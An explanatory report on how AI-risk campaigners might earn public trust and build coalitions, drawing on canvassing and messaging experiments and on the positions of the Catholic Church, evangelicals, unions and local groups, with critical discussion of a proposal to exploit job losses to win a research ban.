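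The effect on support for the law was less certain. The first two follow-up surveys showed no difference. From six weeks on, the surveys defined "transgender", and the canvassed voters then scored 0.36 points higher on a scale from −3 to +3. Broockman and Kalla also showed everyone an advertisement attacking such laws. The canvassed group was still 0.40 points ahead just afterwards and 0.30 points ahead at three months, but both differences only just passed a one-sided test of significance. The trial got a lot of attention partly because Science had, the year before, retracted an article by LaCour and Green on canvassing by the same Los Angeles group.

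*Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) describes three later, larger experiments, in which 230 canvassers talked to 6,869 voters in seven places. The most useful was about unauthorised immigrants. Some canvassers only made arguments, while others made the same arguments but also exchanged stories and listened without judging. Arguments alone had no detectable effect, but conversations with stories improved attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations for at least four months. The other two experiments were again about attitudes towards transgender people. One also had an effect of 0.08, and the other, conducted by telephone, had an effect of 0.04.

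An effect of 0.08 is small, enough to move someone from the middle of the range of opinion past about 3% of other people. Ten points on a thermometer is probably several times as large, so the Miami trial may have had unusually good canvassers, unusually receptive voters or a lucky sample. The effect also doesn't always last. When canvassers talked to people about reducing jail populations, support rose for a week, but the increase held up less well after people heard a counter-argument and after six months.

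Deep canvassing is also slow. Ten-minute conversations with a million voters would take nearly 170,000 hours, not counting travel between houses. A language model could hold these conversations much more cheaply. *Deep Canvassing using AI reduces prejudice toward undocumented immigrants* describes a trial in which 1,108 American adults discussed either immigration or smartphones with a model, and those who discussed immigration became less prejudiced. A campaign on AI risk might find this method awkward to adopt, since it would be using AI to warn people about AI.

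We don't know whether any of this would work for catastrophic risks, since the trials were about prejudice. The Miami conversation relied on memories of being judged unfairly, which most people have, but nobody has a memory of an AI takeover. It seems worth testing an alternative, in which a canvasser might ask about a time when a company or a computer made a decision about someone's life and nobody would explain it, then connect that to losing control of more powerful systems. The trials also measured what voters thought of a group and of policies towards it, so they are only indirect evidence that voters trusted the canvasser.

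The closest example involving a long-term danger comes from Trail, a small smelting town in British Columbia, where the group Neighbours United canvassed for renewable energy from 2020 to 2022. Future of Good's *Deep canvassing* reports that over 40% of residents became more supportive, and that in April 2022 the council voted unanimously to move the town to green energy by 2050. There was no comparison group, so we can't know how many residents would have changed their minds anyway. Renewable energy also gives residents something they can see, which a treaty on superintelligence would not.

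### Arguing from the listener's values

Moral reframing means arguing for a policy from the audience's moral values instead of the speaker's. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer popularized the idea in 2013, when they found that conservatives and liberals differed much less about the environment after reading about pollution as something that defiles people and places. That message draws on purity, a value that appeals more to conservatives, whereas most environmental campaigns talk about care and harm. On AI, a speaker might tell a church group that no company should build a replacement for human beings, and tell a union branch that a few billionaires shouldn't decide everyone's future.

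Larger tests of climate messages give less reason to expect tailoring to help much. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six of them changed several attitudes, by between one and four percentage points. They worked about equally well on members of both parties, whereas a message designed for conservatives should work much better on conservatives. None of the ten increased donations to environmental causes. Five smaller studies earlier in the same project, with 3,216 people in total, found limited evidence that three much-cited strategies persuaded people.

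A gain of two or three points can still matter in a close vote, and messages cost much less than canvassing. But changing someone's opinion of a policy is different from getting them to trust the speaker. In the experiment by Gligorić and colleagues, conservatives did not trust scientists more after reading about findings that suited their beliefs.

Reframing can also make a speaker dishonest. A secular researcher who starts talking about the sanctity of creation because a consultant told her to is pretending, and her audience may well notice. She can avoid this by choosing a reason that she believes and her audience shares. Most people who fear human extinction also care about children and dislike unaccountable power, so they have plenty of reasons to choose from.

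### Does it matter who speaks?

John Sherman, a former television producer who now campaigns on AI risk, wants "an army of surrogates who are regular people" to talk to their own communities. Otherwise, he told Transformer, the public hears from "strangers from a foreign land". Most experiments on messengers, however, have found that changing the speaker makes little difference.

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans a short text saying that AI would either help or harm the environment, and attributed it to either a scientist or a news outlet. On a scale from −100 to 100, the negative text lowered people's view of AI's environmental impact by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from a news outlet. The positive text raised it by about 20 points from either source. The source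 made a difference to only one of the outcomes they measured, how much people wanted a refrigerator with AI.

But scientists and journalists are both educated professionals, so the experiment couldn't show what would happen if a neighbour or a pastor delivered the message. *Shared demographic characteristics do not reliably facilitate persuasion in interpersonal conversations* comes closer to testing this. It pooled eight experiments with 6,139 people on four topics and found that conversations worked about as well whether or not the two people shared an age group, gender or race. In Miami, both transgender and non-transgender canvassers changed minds. Showing conservatives some conservative scientists did not increase their trust in science.

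This could be consistent with the evidence that people trust scientists who seem to share their politics if a conversation gives a voter better evidence than a label does. A voter who spends ten minutes with someone who listens and doesn't sneer may learn more about whether she is on his side than he would from her age or race. If he reads a paragraph about a conservative scientist, he learns only the label, and he may suspect that somebody picked her for it. This is a guess, because none of these experiments compared a trusted acquaintance with a stranger. Experimenters can't randomly assign the kind of trust people have in a pastor they've known for twenty years.

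A better reason to want local messengers is that people who would refuse to talk to an AI safety researcher will listen to a colleague at the union hall. Churches, unions and local groups can supply many such messengers. The result on shared traits also means that researchers can start talking to people themselves, without waiting for somebody of the right background.

Recruiting speakers who don't sound like researchers is risky for a campaign, because some of them will say things no researcher would, and listeners will hold the campaign responsible. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman a little over two weeks after hiring him as its director of public engagement. Clips had surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want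 to shut AI down.

### Admitting uncertainty and interests

Admitting doubt doesn't reduce trust on average, though many scientists worry that it will make people stop listening. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 experiments that compared stating uncertainty with leaving it out. They found no overall effect on trust in the source, and 23 of the 28 experiments had null results.

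The average hides differences between kinds of uncertainty. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025), which drew on 43 articles, found that scientists were slightly more credible when they admitted gaps in what anyone knows (0.09 standard deviations) and slightly less credible when they said that experts disagree (−0.12). Experts disagree enormously about whether AI will end in catastrophe, so an honest researcher who warns about AI has to acknowledge that disagreement and lose a little credibility. She would lose much more if her listeners later discovered the disagreement for themselves.

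An audience's existing beliefs also affect how it responds to hedging. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) expected people to lose trust in a source that hedged about evidence they already agreed with. A speaker who says "I might be wrong about this" may therefore disappoint her supporters while reassuring sceptics. That is acceptable for someone trying to reach people outside her circle, but it may explain why campaigners who mostly talk to supporters learn to stop hedging.

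Other signs of honesty have helped in single experiments, several of which are reviewed in the climate megastudy's plan. Koetke and colleagues (2024) found that people trusted a fictional virologist and a fictional climate scientist more when they admitted the limits of their knowledge. Hendriks, Janssen and Jucks (2023) found that readers tended to credit scientists with more expertise when they gave both sides of an argument. The Harvard event at which Greg Kestin put objections to Nate Soares also presented both sides. Kestin and Soares found that people who raised their estimate of the risk also tended to become more confident in it, so hearing objections doesn't seem to have left them confused. The survey didn't ask whether people trusted Soares.

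There is much less evidence on disclosing money and motives. The megastudy may provide some, because one of its 20 messages tells people where climate science gets its funding, but the researchers had collected no data when they published their plan in April 2026. For now, the case for disclosure rests on what happens without it. The investor Marc Andreessen has dismissed warnings about AI as "propaganda" fuelled by "unaccountable dark money". That charge is much weaker against a researcher who volunteers that a foundation close to effective altruism pays her salary. Hidden funding has also damaged alliances when partners found out about it. A researcher needs only one sentence at the start of a talk to say who pays her, what she wants the audience to support and what worries her most.

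### Training people who can explain AI risk

Some groups believe it is easier to teach AI safety to good communicators than communication to AI safety researchers. Singh and Austin Chen founded the Frame Fellowship, which brings video makers to San Francisco and gives them money, studio space and mentors. Its first round, from January to March 2026, took 11 fellows from more than 150 applicants. In eight weeks they made over 260 pieces of content with an estimated seven million views, and 60% of the fellows then won funding or contracts from groups such as ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute, according to *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*. Fellows said eight weeks was too short.

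The second round ran for ten weeks, from September to November 2026, and had 14 fellows. *Meet the Fellows* lists a former CNBC correspondent, an investigative journalist, a reality-television producer and a campaigner who had trained hundreds of spokespeople for the Sunrise Movement, an American climate group. Several worked with an AI safety organisation during the fellowship. One planned to ask strangers on the streets of San Francisco about AI. Another planned a series on possible apocalypses, from bioweapons to rogue superintelligence, and would seek out the people trying to prevent a different one in each episode.

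Frame's seven million views over 260 pieces average about 27,000 each, which is respectable, but views measure reach and don't show that anyone believed the speaker. Video also isn't especially persuasive. *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, by Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, reports two large experiments in which people were more likely to believe an event had happened if they saw it on video, but video changed attitudes only slightly more than text did. Video's main advantage is that millions of people who would never read a report will watch a video.

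80,000 Hours has published unusually full accounts of two such videos. The first, about the *AI 2027* scenario, had 8.9 million views and 1.4 million hours of watching by the end of 2025, though 80,000 Hours had expected only 15,000 to 50,000 views. It cost about $160,000 including staff time, or 11 cents per hour watched. The second, about Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, drew 2.7 million views and cost slightly more in total, or 39 cents per hour watched. *Retrospective and learnings from AI in Context's first two* reports that the team has no good data on who watches or whether the videos change what they do. The team guesses that an hour of watching is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website, a hundredfold range that leaves the videos' value very uncertain.

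Viewers' reactions are weak evidence about trust. More than 97% of ratings on the first video were likes, but people who dislike a video about AI doom mostly don't finish it. Some commenters called it fearmongering. A commenter on the retrospective objected that the video left out how much the scenario depends on its authors' own guesses. That complaint is about honesty, and the research on uncertainty suggests that including the caveat would have done the video little harm.

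Attempts to compare channels have the same gap. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Abramovitch counted minutes watched per dollar, then multiplied by three weights: the audience's importance, how well the message came across and how far he agreed with it. By this measure, good channels produce 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar, against about eight unadjusted minutes from paying YouTube to promote a video. One creator replied that Abramovitch had used the wrong figures for him and that the correct ones raised his score from 18 to 389. Even with perfect data, the weights would still be Abramovitch's opinions, and none of them measures whether viewers came away trusting the speaker.

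ControlAI worked with creators on 14 videos and built online tools for writing to politicians. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) counts over 30,000 people in the United States and Britain who used the tools to send more than 160,000 messages. This is the best sign so far that some viewers act, but it doesn't show how many of the 30,000 came from the videos, or how many were already worried. To find out, a group could show a video to a random half of a sample and count letters from both halves a month later.

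### A disputed claim about water

On 23 September 2025, hundreds of people came to a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, which has about 8,000 residents, to discuss a proposed billion-dollar data centre, reportedly for Meta. The meeting ran past two in the morning. More than a hundred people spoke against the plan, and almost two-thirds of the speakers mentioned water. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* reports that water is also the reason the press most often gives for local opposition across the country. The article argues that concern about water is greatly exaggerated, because data centres use little of it compared with factories, farms or leisure. It argues that complaints about electricity are better founded, since data centres use a great deal of it and other customers sometimes pay for the new power lines.

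Suppose a researcher who fears superintelligence goes to a meeting like this one to find allies. A resident says the data centre will drain the town's wells. The researcher thinks that is exaggerated, and she is next to speak.

She could correct him, which would be honest and would show that she knows something, but she would be contradicting him in front of his neighbours and in favour of the company. Kalla and Broockman argue that people resist persuasion when changing their minds would mean admitting a mistake, and that is hard to do at a public meeting. Many in the room would conclude that she was on Meta's side. She might also be wrong, because national comparisons with farming don't show how one building will affect one town's wells.

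She could repeat the claim, and the room would probably like her for it. The experiment by Brodeur and colleagues suggests that it would also help her cause, since reading about AI's environmental harms raised support for regulating AI companies by about five points on their 200-point scale. But she believes the claim is false. If the company's engineer then produced the figures to refute it, the residents would have reason to doubt everything else she had told them, including what she said about superintelligence, which they can't check.

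Saying nothing about water is easier to defend, because she has no duty to correct every error she hears and could talk about something else. Her silence gets harder to justify if the planners are about to base a decision on the claim, or if someone asks her directly. It becomes dishonest once she signs a leaflet that includes the claim.

Campaigners disagree about whether to correct residents' errors about data centres. Those who favour corrections value the field's reputation for accuracy more than any one alliance. Anton Leicht told Transformer that expert credibility is one of AI safety's strongest assets, and he worries that a badly run popular movement could ruin it. Others think the corrections do more harm than the errors. They say residents hear another educated outsider calling them stupid, when their real complaint is that a company can change their town without caring what they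 think. Sherman says campaigners should "run full speed ahead" towards people who are worried about data centres.

Both sides are partly right, and the researcher doesn't have to choose between them. Nobody has tested corrections at a town meeting, but the canvassing trials suggest that she should start by asking questions. She could say she'd like to know how much water the company plans to take and from where, and that the planners should make the company publish the figure before they vote. This is honest and useful to the man with the well, who might turn out to be right. If he asks what she expects, she should tell him that, from what she has read, most data centres use less water than people fear, and that she is more worried about his electricity bill. She can also tell him who pays her and why she came.

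## What do churches, unions and local groups bring, and what do they want in return?

Organisers usually approach existing groups before they recruit individuals, because a group's members are already organised. A researcher invited to speak at a union branch reaches people who already pay dues, meet every month and know how to contact a legislator, whereas a good talk at a planning meeting may bring her just a few new contacts. Organisers in Pennsylvania's Working Families Party, whose ten member organisations represent 100,000 residents, describe their approach in an account on Beaver County Blue, a left-wing site in the west of the state. They began by winning over leaders, who then took the message to communities "whose trust they'd already earned".

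These groups also last. A parish will probably still be meeting in twenty years, whereas someone who joins a campaign after watching a video may forget it within months. The drawback for campaigners is that each group has its own purposes, and its leaders answer to members who joined for them.

### The Catholic Church

On 25 May 2026 Pope Leo XIV released *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical, which is a pope's official teaching letter to the Catholic Church's 1.4 billion members. In it he wrote that humanity must "disarm" AI. According to Ahmed's *Pope Leo XIV says humanity needs to disarm AI*, Leo meant that people should stop treating AI as an arms race, not give it up. He also warned that a handful of companies now control digital systems, and that some autonomous weapons are slipping beyond human control.

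Leo's reasons come from Catholic social teaching, the Church's doctrine on work, property and the common good, which began with an encyclical on industrial capitalism in 1891. In that tradition, work is part of a dignified life, and people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Leo therefore asks for retraining for displaced workers, an international framework to curb the technological arms race, and public discussion of the values that companies build into AI. Aligning machines with human values is not enough, he wrote, if a few people choose the values. This concern applies to AI safety researchers as well as to companies.

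The encyclical does not discuss superintelligence or extinction. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026) compared it to an AI ethics paper from 2022 and pointed out that retraining won't solve the problem if AI takes most jobs. Earlier Vatican documents went further. One, quoted in Compact's *How the Pope Can Fight AI Disaster*, discussed artificial general intelligence, or AI that could replace every aspect of human intelligence, and warned of "profound consequences that risk escaping human control". In *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, Haggstrom was willing to forgive Leo's thin treatment of work for the sake of an alliance against reckless developers, but considered his silence on existential risk a worse flaw.

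The Vatican has since moved closer to the researchers. The News International's *Pope Leo warns of AI apocalypse, urges strict global ethics oversight* (2026) reports that Leo renewed his warnings in September. His chief diplomat, Cardinal Pietro Parolin, said that humanity's future really was at risk and that no country could deal with the danger alone (24 Kanal's *Папа Римський назвав ризик ШІ-апокаліпсису одним із головних викликів*). On 30 October the Pontifical Academy for Life and the Future of Life Institute held a joint meeting of scientists and Church officials. 24 Chasa's *Ватиканът събра водещи световни експерти по изкуствен интелект* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell told the meeting that the leading AI developers admit their work may well kill everyone.

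Pope Leo's first point to the scientists that day was that the future of AI depends on human choices, including the choice to reject some of its uses (quoted in Marcus 2026, *Report from the Vatican*). He added that many of the ethical principles are already known but that the world lacks institutions to apply them (Catholic Culture, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*).

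Pope Leo has not asked for what MIRI wants. Wysocki (2026), in *What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'*, notes that he was talking about a pause well before September's alarm. But his encyclical recommends only "a slower pace in adopting AI", and only "at times". A company could still train a far more powerful model while schools and hospitals took their time adopting the old one. The Church can bring ministers and scientists together, and it has parishes in nearly every country, but it is unclear whether Catholics will vote or write letters because of an encyclical.

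### Evangelical and interfaith leaders

Some American evangelicals came closer to the researchers' position a year earlier. In May 2025 two evangelical leaders wrote to President Trump supporting powerful AI tools that cure diseases, "but not autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". Perrigo reports in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* that they also warned against automating human labour.

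860 AM The Answer's *Evangelical Leaders Call on Trump to Lead with Godly Wisdom* describes a modest request for a presidential advisory council on the ethics of AI. According to Fox News, the leaders' letter called Trump the "AI President" and attributed his position to "Divine Providence". The signatories can get a hearing in a White House that dismisses most AI safety groups, but they are unlikely to lead a campaign against the administration's policy.

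That October, evangelical and Jewish leaders meeting in Rome signed a stronger statement. They reasoned that people are made in God's image and are responsible for looking after the world, and that nobody should worship a machine. Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* quotes their "collective moral red line" against developing superintelligence until people agree that it is safe, controllable and wanted by the public. The president of the National Association of Evangelicals was one of the signers.

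Ordinary congregations may have more immediate worries than catastrophic risk. In 2023 the Southern Baptist Convention passed a resolution urging "the utmost care and discernment" with AI. Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies* describes it as probably the first such statement by a major denomination. In June 2026 Southern Baptist leaders issued another statement, published by Lifeway (2026), about how AI shapes people's view of God and of themselves. About six in ten Protestant churchgoers are concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, according to survey figures in Baptist Press' *Lifeway, SBC leaders respond to research findings with AI in Christian ministry* (2026). A pastor who invites a researcher to speak may mainly want to know what to tell a teenager who confides in a chatbot instead of her parents. The researcher should be ready to answer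 that before she discusses superintelligence.

### Parents and young people

Parents whose children have died can support the case for regulation with personal testimony that researchers can't give. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, and his father testified to the US Senate in September 2025. Such parents want companies to design products that don't harm children, and they want courts to hold companies liable for products that do.

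Parents RISE!, the anti-bullying charity David's Legacy Foundation and the youth group Design It For Us have also endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), the broader statement of priorities that Bannon and Nader backed. But signing a declaration commits a group to very little. A father who came to talk about his son may not want to talk about rogue superintelligence, and a decent campaigner won't press him to.

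Encode, a youth group that began by opposing biased algorithms, went further in taking up the researchers' concerns when it co-sponsored SB 1047. Young campaigners can argue with some force that they'll live longest with the results of today's policy. A youth group's weakness is that its members grow up, so it has to keep recruiting in a way that a parish or union doesn't.

### Neighbours of data centres

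People who oppose a nearby data centre usually want only to stop it from being built. Their reasons often predate AI. Protect PT, a residents' group in south-western Pennsylvania, objects to powering AI with gas from fracking, citing residents' health, the climate and the damage caused when earlier fossil-fuel booms ended.

Some activists see a larger purpose in these disputes. *The Fight Against Big Tech's AI Takeover Must Continue Past the Midterms* (McCoy, 2026) links them to campaigns against surveillance cameras and describes both as part of a struggle against the political power of technology billionaires. McCoy wants workers and communities to take control of technology and direct it to socially useful ends. A researcher who fears superintelligence could agree with much of that, since she too objects to a few companies deciding for everyone.

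Neighbourhood groups bring people who will stay at a meeting until two in the morning, which few AI campaigns can match. But a developer who loses in one township can try the next. A wind-powered data centre would also satisfy many of Protect PT's objections, even if it trained the same AI model.

### What unions ask for

The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, has 65 member unions. At its June 2026 convention, leaders spoke under a banner reading "AI should work for us", according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026). They attacked software that monitors staff, digital copies of performers and discriminatory algorithms. The AFL-CIO had also warned supporters in a message that companies steal creative work "to train AI to replace us". These complaints concern how employers use AI rather than how powerful it becomes.

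Individual unions have their own demands. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, struck in 2023 partly to ensure that members must consent to digital copies of themselves and be paid for them. The American Federation of Teachers joined a coalition, listed by the AI Now Institute, that objected to letting the industry write the federal AI plan. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the Teamsters backed a Massachusetts bill to require a human safety operator in every autonomous vehicle.

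Unions bring money, lobbyists and members in almost every district. The AFL-CIO's AI programme includes a nationwide effort to educate and mobilise workers and a task force on state and local AI safety policy (AFL-CIO). But unions disagree among themselves. Building workers want to construct data centres, so leaders at the convention rejected the moratorium proposed by Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. In Pittsburgh, electricians gain from AI construction while creative and news workers feel threatened, according to the local newsroom PublicSource. A campaigner who requires supporters to back a moratorium on data centres will probably have to choose between people who live near the sites and the electricians who work on them.

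### Could lost jobs lead to a ban on AI research?

Sterri and Skjelbred argue in *Automation and its Discontents* (2025) that unions could eventually do far more than improve contracts. They think humanity may need a long-lasting ban on advanced AI research, and that anger about lost jobs could create the political pressure for one.

Sterri and Skjelbred were answering the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, who had suggested that preventing AI accidents might keep the public complacent. On that view, it might be better to let accidents happen and use them to win a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred object that companies can dismiss a small accident as a glitch more easily than they can explain away mass unemployment. They add that a very large accident might come too late, and that there might be no accident at all before an AI is too powerful to stop.

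They argue that if AI replaces workers quickly, many won't be able to retrain in time, and others won't bother because they expect AI to take the next job too. These workers would grow angry, as the Luddites did when machines displaced textile workers, and small businesses facing ruin would join the unions. Labour movements would then coordinate across borders and press governments to sign and enforce a global ban on frontier AI research, meaning work on the most powerful systems. The ban would protect jobs and, incidentally, protect humanity from superintelligence.

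The speed of job losses strongly affects whether a mass movement forms. If jobs disappear slowly, governments can calm discontent with small concessions, and workers may blame themselves for failing to learn new skills. In focus groups run by Trippenbach and colleagues, participants thought it was up to them to retrain, which suggests that this self-blame has already begun. Sterri and Skjelbred also observe that businesses have been slow to adopt AI, which by their reasoning makes a mass movement less likely.

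Sterri and Skjelbred conclude from this that, in the short run, people who want a ban might do well to support faster automation and oppose measures that soften its effects, such as labour protections or a universal basic income, because "workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion". Under this strategy, some members of the AI safety community would speed up automation while others built the coalition to exploit the backlash. They acknowledge that this might fail as soon as anyone found out.

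They also consider the objection that mass unemployment could leave more skilled people willing to misuse AI, bring authoritarians to power or raise the risk of war. Another objection is that AI might become dangerous before it has taken many jobs. They reply that investors won't keep paying for ever larger models without profits, so companies will have to sell products that replace workers first. That is plausible but far from certain, because a company might earn plenty from programmers and office workers who use AI and keep their jobs.

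The weakest step in the argument is from workers' anger to support for a ban on research. If a worker loses her job to an existing AI system, stopping work on the next one won't bring her job back. She has more reason to want an income or limits on what employers may automate. Sterri and Skjelbred think that a ban on deployment alone would be fragile and would let dangerous research continue, but that gives researchers, not her, a reason to prefer a research ban. The Luddites are not an encouraging precedent either, since the British government sent in troops and the machines stayed. A global ban would also need China's participation, and the Communist Party does not allow independent unions there.

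The ethical defence is weak too. Sterri and Skjelbred concede that the strategy is "ethically dubious", but argue that society usually permits firms to replace workers because almost everyone gains from automation in the long run. Their plan would stop AI's advance before many of those gains arrived, so the gains would justify much less of the harm to workers. Nor does this argument justify opposing unemployment benefits so that people suffer more.

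### A ban or a share of the gains?

So far, unions have mostly won a say in how employers use AI. Partnership on AI's *These 3 agreements secured AI protections for 30000 union workers* presents such bargaining as good for both sides. Partnership on AI has technology companies as members, so it has reasons to favor that conclusion, but the agreements are real. In March 2025 Pennsylvania's government signed a binding side letter with SEIU Local 668, which represents nearly 10,000 state employees. The letter set up a group of managers and workers to discuss generative AI (Partnership on AI's *How the Pennsylvania government and a major union agreed to AI protections*).

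Some union leaders have gone further. Wilkins reported in Futurism that the heads of several large unions joined Sanders in June 2026 to renew his call for a pause in AI development until workers have adequate safety nets. A pause is closer to a ban than anything in a contract, but generous unemployment pay would do much to meet the condition.

So unions would probably choose a share of the gains over a ban, if those were the options and the share looked secure. The best argument against that preference is that unions could lose the bargaining power they need to demand a share, which comes from employers needing their members to work. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, points out in Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* that superintelligence could by definition replace every human job. If that happened, a strike would cost an employer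 nothing, and workers would depend on the goodwill of governments and whoever owned the machines. A researcher can make this case to a union without first asking it to care about extinction, and without hoping that anyone loses their job.

### A small coalition in Pittsburgh

Max Blair, an oboist in the Pittsburgh Symphony, founded the Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition in February 2026. The coalition recruits local organisations and lobbies members of Congress for an international treaty on frontier AI. Blair wrote in PublicSource that the coalition was nonpartisan and "not anti-AI", and that only a movement on the scale of the one for nuclear disarmament could change the course of AI.

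Blair's coalition is much smaller than that. He writes in *You should start a local org to lobby your representatives* that it takes him two to six hours a week. The League of Women Voters of Greater Pittsburgh and the local musicians' union joined early, but then growth slowed, and he isn't sure why. Other members have included a university effective altruism group and the Pitt Democrats. Blair had assumed he would need at least 15 organisations before anyone took him seriously, but a congressional office met him when he had far fewer.

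The staff member Blair met was already worried about existential risk and had been urging "the boss" to take it more seriously. The member of Congress kept replying that he needed to see that it was a top priority for his constituents. Blair asked for work towards a treaty, offering MIRI's draft as a model, and for a non-binding resolution in favour of one. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, he sent the office reliable coverage. That led to a second, longer meeting with the assistant who handles AI, and the assistant still welcomes his updates.

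Blair says no law or public statement has resulted so far. This account covers one coalition and comes from its founder, and the first person he met already agreed with him. He has not yet given the member of Congress what the member asked for. A list of organisations shows that some local leaders are concerned, but not that their members would vote on the issue. Still, a few hours a week is a small commitment for a regular contact in Congress. Recruiting individuals in the same city looks harder, though the evidence is slight. The event page for PauseAIPGH's *'If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies' AI Safety Vigil* lists one attendee, though others may have come without registering.

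Blair also had an advantage most researchers lack, since he is a professional musician and one of the first groups to join was the musicians' union.

### What a fair exchange would involve

Researchers have mostly contributed by explaining AI to their partners. At Penn State's conference for union leaders, *What Union Leaders Need to Know about Artificial Intelligence*, academics explained how AI works and how it might affect jobs, and front-line workers then described how it was already affecting theirs. The Future of Life Institute helped bring Russell and other experts to the Vatican. It has also spent money, including $8 million on advertisements in five American states under the slogan "Protect What's Human", according to Dawn.

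In return, researchers and AI companies want credibility. Tegmark praised the Vatican's "strong moral leadership" (Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican’s ‘strong moral leadership’ on AI*). Anthropic's co-founder Chris Olah sat beside the pope at the encyclical's launch and asked for "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend". He may well have meant it, but appearing there also benefited Anthropic.

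Partners have reason to fear being used. Jamie Brown, who leads National Nurses United, told the AFL-CIO convention that billionaires with no interest in workers' well-being had made them hollow promises about technology. Chrissy Lynch, who leads the Massachusetts AFL-CIO, said of an AI executive order from Governor Newsom that "it's just more research, and what we need is action". Neither was talking about AI safety groups. But those groups find research easiest to offer, and a nurse who has heard many promises about technology may not care whether a visitor comes from a safety group or another part of the industry.

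A fairer offer would be to help with something the partner already wants. A researcher who hopes a union will support independent testing of AI models could first testify for the union's bill on workplace monitoring, which needs her expertise even if it may do nothing about superintelligence. She should let the union change her proposal before anyone signs it, and tell union officers early if she wants a limit on data centres that their electricians would oppose. The officers could reasonably ask whether she supports decent unemployment pay.

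## How can left and right back the same policy?

People can support the same law for different reasons, and cross-political coalitions usually depend on this. Their members agree on a demand and leave their reasons out of it, because they would fight over the reasons.

Left and right can back the same policy through what legal scholars call an incompletely theorized agreement. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, observed that people in legal disputes often agree on the result of a case, and on a fairly narrow explanation for it, without agreeing on any deeper principle. When a general idea divides them, they move to something more specific. Neighbours do the same when they petition for a lower speed limit outside a school. One fears for her children, another hates the noise and a third hopes his house will be worth more, but the council only needs to know that they all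 want 20 miles an hour. Sunstein suggested in his lectures *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* that such agreements also play a large part in democratic discussion.

*Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) also describes agreements on abstract phrases, such as "freedom of speech", among people who disagree about much else. Constitutions and declarations about AI both need such phrases. A campaign usually needs both kinds of agreement, since an abstract phrase can bring hundreds of groups together but a legislature votes on particulars. Agreement on particulars is harder for campaigners than for judges, because judges have to decide the case in front of them, whereas a coalition member who dislikes a clause can leave.

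Bruce Yandle, an economist who was executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave a less flattering account of shared demands in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). He pointed out that Baptists lobbied for laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays, and that bootleggers supported the same laws because the laws shut down their competitors for the day. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, he added that Baptists care about a rule's principle and bootleggers about its details. Bootleggers wanted to stop legal sales on Sundays but would never have backed a ban on Sunday drinking.

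His best example is the US Clean Air Act of 1977, which made every new coal-fired power plant install expensive scrubbers, even if it burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did producers of dirty coal in the eastern states, because their cleaner western rivals had lost an advantage. In AI policy, the bootlegger might be a large company that lobbies for safety tests so expensive that only large companies can afford them. Selfish support doesn't make a law bad, just as the man thinking of his house price doesn't make the speed limit bad. But campaigners who care mostly about the principle should read the details of a law as carefully as the company's lawyers do.

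### How conservatives turned against mass imprisonment

In 1992 George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton competed to look toughest on crime. By the 2016 campaign, several Republican candidates and Hillary Clinton all wanted to send fewer people to prison. Dagan and Teles (2015), in *How Conservatives Turned Against Mass Incarceration*, call this agreement "transpartisan" because committed people on the left and right reached the same policy separately and the centre followed, whereas in an ordinary bipartisan deal politicians near the centre bargain their way to a compromise. Liberals blamed structural racism for the size of the prison population, while conservatives saw prisons as wasteful government and offenders as people God could redeem.

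The conservative case began with Charles Colson, an aide to Richard Nixon who went to prison over the Watergate scandal, became a born-again Christian and founded a prison ministry in 1976. Other conservatives thought his views on prison eccentric, but they couldn't dismiss him, because he agreed with them about abortion and gay rights. His ministry also brought thousands of evangelicals face to face with prisoners. Pat Nolan, a former Republican leader in the California Assembly who had served 25 months himself, then recruited old friends from the conservative movement, including the anti-tax campaigner Grover Norquist. In 1993, Norquist had urged conservatives to use crime as a replacement for the Cold War. He changed his mind as he heard ideas from people he respected, such as David Keene, a former chairman of the American Conservative Union.

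*How Do You Get Ideologues to Change Their Minds* (2016), the sociologist Heather Schoenfeld's Washington Monthly review of Dagan and Teles's later book, explains this through what the psychologist Dan Kahan calls "identity vouching". When a respected member of a political group vouches for a new position, others in the group can adopt it without feeling like traitors. Colson could do this because his audience had watched him for decades. The experiments on messengers couldn't create that familiarity.

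According to Reason, the reformers also spoke to Republicans in what Dagan and Teles call an "indigenous" language, telling them that prisons were one more government programme that cost too much and produced poor results. But money wasn't the only reason for reform. Dagan and Teles (2014) note in *How Unlikely Allies Can Roll Back America's Prison Boom* that Texas passed its landmark reform in 2007, when it had a healthy budget surplus.

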